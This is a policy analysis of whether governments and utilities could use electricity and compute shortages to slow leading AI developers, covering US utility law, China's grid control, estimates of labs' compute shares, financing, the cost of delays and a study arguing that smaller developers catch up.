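An energy regulator probably couldn't, on its own, require outside experts to test the models trained at a large AI data centre before the centre is connected. In 1976 the Supreme Court considered whether the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, could ban job discrimination at the utilities it regulated. The court held that the commission's duty to the "public interest" did not let it pursue public welfare in general, so it could act on discrimination only as far as it affected matters such as electricity rates. Testing AI models has even less to do with rates than job discrimination does.

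The duty to treat similar customers alike is another obstacle. Federal law forbids "undue" discrimination in transmission, and state laws generally have a similar rule for retail service. A utility can treat a 500-megawatt data centre differently from a shop because the data centre puts more strain on the grid. That reason doesn't justify treating two data centres differently when they draw the same power in the same way, even if only one contains a dangerous model.

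A state legislature is in a much stronger position, because it can change the duties of its own utilities and has broad authority over retail electricity and land use. Its motive could still matter, though. Federal law reserves nuclear safety to the federal government, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on new nuclear plants because it accepted that the state's reasons were economic. By the same reasoning, a state that limits data centres to keep electricity bills down would be fairly safe. A state that openly used electricity to regulate AI would risk having its law struck down if Congress reserved AI safety to the federal government. It should expect a lawsuit either way, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

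A state can also regulate developers directly, as California already does, but withholding electricity can impose a larger penalty. California's 2025 law on advanced AI caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount that an idle one-gigawatt site loses in roughly 80 minutes.

That penalty is easiest to use before a site opens. Cutting off an existing customer is harder. In the leading case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that Memphis's utility, which now serves xAI, had to give customers notice and a chance to dispute their bills before disconnecting them. A safety rule would need a similar procedure, and a developer could keep operating its site during the dispute.

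The electricity customer may not be the developer. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle leases them and OpenAI uses the computing power. A state could make the landlord responsible for its tenants, much as the new US export rule makes data centre operators check who their customers are. This could work on a campus with one tenant, where developers tend to train their largest models. In a shared building, cutting the power would also shut down the servers of other tenants, such as banks and hospitals, so the state would need the operator to switch off only the developer's servers.

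A developer's best response to a condition it dislikes is to build elsewhere. It can't move a finished data centre, but it can put the next one in another state, and can often run its models on servers elsewhere in the meantime. States compete for data centres with tax exemptions, so a condition in one state mainly gives the others an advantage. Moving abroad is harder because of export licences, and the developer would still be subject to US law. A federal rule would therefore be much harder to avoid than a state one, particularly if it also covered sites that generate their own power.

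The closest federal precedent is President Biden's January 2025 order telling agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, with conditions on security and on assessing the national security risks of the models developed there. Developers could accept the conditions or build on private land, so the legal risk was low. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. Attaching conditions to a benefit, such as land or a tax exemption, is legally the most promising route, but a developer that can do without the benefit can ignore the conditions.

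### A state that controls its grid

China's central government owns the country's two main grid companies, so it doesn't need to persuade an independent utility or regulator. Some provinces already use cheap power to steer developers towards domestic chips.

China has also cut off electricity to shut down a computing industry, cryptocurrency mining. In June 2021 authorities in Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mines within two days, as part of a national crackdown. Cambridge University researchers estimated that China's share of the computing power behind Bitcoin fell from 46% in April to zero in July.

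Much of the industry moved abroad, especially to the United States and Kazakhstan, but some of it stayed and operated in secret. By September, China's measured share was back to about 22%, which the Cambridge researchers attributed largely to this covert mining.

An AI developer would find it harder to hide than a Bitcoin miner does. Miners can split their machines among many small sites, but training a large model usually takes thousands of closely linked chips, whose electricity use would stand out on a meter. The Chinese government could therefore probably stop a developer's training in China within days. It has shown little interest in doing so because it wants its AI companies to grow, and provinces that want the investment would be reluctant to help.

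## How much does a shortage slow a leading developer?

A general shortage of chips or power slows the richest AI developers least, because they can pay more for whatever is available. How long this advantage lasts depends on how much of the world's compute they already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025.

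The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how quickly buyers install their chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million. The three developers probably used fewer than 4 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives later estimates for five developers:

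| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain. Both companies own far more compute than their AI laboratories use, because much of it goes to ranking adverts and posts or, in Google's case, to serving cloud customers.

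### Outbidding everyone else

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so in a shortage they can outbid smaller customers. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, and part of the second. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. The hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

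Suppose the leading developers use 20 of the world's 100 units of compute and want four times as much next year. If the world's total triples to 300, they take 80 and leave 220 for everyone else. If a shortage holds the total to 200, they can still take 80, which leaves 120. The leaders pay higher prices but get all the compute they wanted, while everyone else gets 45% less than they would have without the shortage.

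Leaders can avoid a slowdown this way only while their share of chips is small. In the shortage year there are 100 new units, and the leaders need 60 of them. If they had started with 40 units, they would have needed 120, so the shortage would have slowed them even if they had bought every new chip. The same is true of any starting share above one third.

OpenAI and Anthropic alone had 15–20% at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, so

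share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

They would reach a third in a little under two years and 80% in about five. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. New capacity worldwide was growing about 2.5-fold. Spending doesn't track compute exactly, because chips improve and rents rise, but the two developers still seem to be gaining share. A general shortage could therefore start to slow them directly in late 2027.

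If a government restricts one developer, for example by refusing it a licence or a grid connection, the developer can't get around the restriction by paying more. It may still be able to rent computing capacity from someone who already has chips and power.

### Does money run out first?

Leading developers plan to build far more than they can fund from earnings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic borrows. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with it.

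About $34.5 billion of this debt is for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A company set up for this purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that is not guaranteed, which is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion is for data centres at five sites, where Google partly guarantees the rent.

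Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. That seems right for a developer with fast-growing revenue and suppliers willing to share the risk. But Broadcom's and Google's guarantees would be least reliable in a slump, when both companies would have to pay out just as demand for their chips fell.

Even a rich developer pays more when computing power is scarce, as Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show. The company made an operating loss and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Those contracts came to $5 billion, and the loss was $567 million, after a $974 million profit the quarter before (Makhana Mornings, *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus*, 2026). A premium of only 13% over long-term contract prices would account for the whole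 loss. However, the quarter also included a $2 billion charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from about $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion in three months. Revenue grew by 47% over the same period, and the share spent on compute and infrastructure rose from 48% to 58%. The shortage reduced Anthropic's profit, but the company kept growing and could still pay for compute.

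Anthropic's commitments are a bigger financial risk. EconoTimes reports $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments and a further estimated $150–175 billion of compute payments. The purchase and lease commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over many years, but Anthropic can't make them unless its revenue keeps growing fast. OpenAI is in a weaker position. It had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

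An article in The Information argues that capital is already the main bottleneck. It introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that need large sums to buy chips before they can rent them out. Capital may well be the limit for companies like these, and for start-ups, while chips are still the limit for Anthropic.

Money could also limit the leaders once they can no longer grow by taking a larger share. Global spending on AI data centres and chips is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year would then require this spending to more than double annually. After two doublings it would be about 12% of today's US GDP, which hardly seems possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

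### What a delay costs

Epoch AI finds that the compute of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a data centre planned to match the largest would have only a quarter of the largest one's compute if it opened 14 months late, because the record would have doubled twice.

This assumes that the developer would otherwise have matched the record, that its rivals stay on trend, and that it opens the site as first planned, without using the delay to fit newer chips. The loss is smaller if the trend is slower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months over a longer period, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months.

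| Delay | Share of the record, doubling every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| 6 months | 55% | 63% | 66% |
| 14 months | 25% | 34% | 38% |
| 24 months | 9% | 16% | 19% |

How far a delay sets a developer back depends heavily on which months it covers, because the size of the largest site grows in jumps rather than along a smooth curve. xAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Epoch AI lists no larger site until October 2027. If Colossus 2 had been 14 months late, it would still have been the world's largest site when it opened. Two and a half months later, a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have had three times as much compute.

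One late site also matters less to a developer that uses many sites. At the end of 2025 the world's largest site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, little more than a quarter of what OpenAI used in total. If a developer quadruples its compute every year and a late site would have provided 20% of that compute, the developer is at first only about two months behind its plan.

If a shortage delays every developer by 14 months, each has about a quarter of the compute it planned, but none falls behind the others. That would matter to a government that wanted to slow AI as a whole, but holding back one company would require delaying that company alone.

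### Training, experiments and users

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce finished models.

Suppose a developer that splits its compute evenly between serving users and research and development loses 20% of the total. If it keeps serving users as before, research and development loses 40% of its compute. If final training runs take a fifth of the research budget, which is a guess, the developer could keep those at full size too and halve the compute for experiments. Its next model would then arrive on time, but later models would be held back because researchers find better methods by running experiments.

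A developer can easily protect its final training runs from a general shortage because they use only a small share of its computing power. With a million H100-equivalents, it could do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once. But a very large run needs many closely linked chips, so delays to large sites slow training the most.

Users are the first to notice a shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that some business customers had moved to competitors. Developers can also save compute in ways that disrupt users less. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how ChatGPT's automatic mode sends easy questions to cheaper models, and how Anthropic made a smaller model the default. Since customers bring in the money that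 pays for compute, a developer has good reason to cut experiments before service.

Research increasingly competes with serving customers for the chips that run models, so a shortage of those chips now slows research as well. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay.

### Getting more from the same chips

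Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world could produce with 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. It assumes the chips all run Kimi K2.6, a large model from Moonshot that anyone can download.

The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000, and only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Output falls because, for every token, a chip has to read its stored record of the user's prompt as well as the model's parameters. Many users can share one reading of the parameters, but each needs a separate record, which grows with the length of the prompt. AI agents that work on software often have very long prompts, so they use up capacity much faster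 than ordinary chatbot users do.

The supply estimate is fairly careful. Epoch AI adjusted it to fit 111 test runs on real hardware, which cut the figure for short prompts from 36 billion to 20 billion. Demand is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumed that every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as engineers at Meta and Apple reportedly do, which gave 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. But the tenfold figure comes from counts that mix small models with large ones and include the free summaries in Google Search.

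If both trends hold, the ratio of demand to supply will grow 2.9-fold each year. The Blackwell chips would be enough for more than four years with the lowest demand and short prompts, but with the highest demand and long prompts, eight times as many were already needed. The estimates support the claim that demand is growing faster than supply, but they don't establish when demand exceeds supply.

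Better hardware makes up for part of a shortage. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute, measured in H100-equivalents, had grown 2.6-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity index also counts memory and communication between chips, which H100-equivalents leave out. By these figures, each H100-equivalent could do about 77% more agent work than a year earlier, so a developer with the newer mix of chips could run as many agents as before with 43% less compute.

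This gain comes only with newer chips, though, so it does little for a developer that can't get them. Some of it presumably comes from faster memory, which is the scarcest component. Capacity still grew less than half as fast as estimated demand.

Software can raise output on chips a developer already has. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips read from memory less often. Epoch AI estimates that this increases total output by 60–100%. Most large providers probably use it already, so they can't count on the same gain again.

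The biggest savings come from smaller models that match older, larger ones. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That estimate already includes better hardware, so we can't multiply it by the 4.6. The savings also help only users who are content with last year's level of ability. In a shortage, the largest models become more expensive and everyday users move to smaller ones.

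### Do smaller developers catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a large lead in compute will eventually give a developer little advantage. They start from a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × compute^(−0.155).

No amount of compute can bring a model's loss below 1.7. The rest of the loss shrinks slowly as compute grows, so each improvement takes more compute than the last. A developer with a quarter of its rival's compute, the gap after the 14-month delay, has only 24% more loss above 1.7.

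Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on a model. The "meek" one spends $1,000 on every new model, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms that improve 2.8 times. By their formula, the gap in loss between the two developers' models peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years, the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much and the gap has shrunk to 0.09.

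The paper also considers a case where the leader's spending stops growing after five years, for example because of a limit on energy. In that case, the gap in loss hardly changes. If the paper is right, a shortage does a leading developer little harm, and governments can't keep advanced AI rare by restricting compute alone.

The weakest step in the argument is from loss to what an AI system can do. Gundlach and colleagues recognise that a small difference in loss may correspond to a large difference in ability. They also recognise that their model may not apply when AI systems learn by reinforcement or from text they generate themselves, both of which leading developers now rely on heavily. The argument may also fail when systems compete directly, as in attacking and defending computer networks, where a slightly better system can win most of the time.

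Their own evidence is mixed. On a test of academic knowledge, cheap models had been catching up with the best ones. But in their comparison of models by size, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

Newer evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October 2026. Kimi K2.6 looks further behind. In May, when it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's general index, its score was close to GPT-5's from the previous August.

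A lag in months is a poor test of the argument, however, because in Gundlach and colleagues' model the meek developer falls almost six months further behind every year even while the gap in loss shrinks. The companies behind the best open-weight models are also poor examples of meek developers, since some of them train on clusters of 10,000 chips or more.

Prices are a better test of whether the remaining gap matters. In May 2026 OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6. Customers were still moving to the best models so quickly that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in five months. A lead of a few months is evidently worth a lot of money for work such as programming, so losing compute would still hurt a leading developer badly.

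Gundlach and colleagues are more convincing about how abilities spread. Within a year, open-weight models can do most of what the leading models can, including Chinese ones developed despite a shortage of chips. A government that restricts compute to keep a dangerous ability out of general use can therefore expect to delay its spread by months, which it could use to prepare defences.
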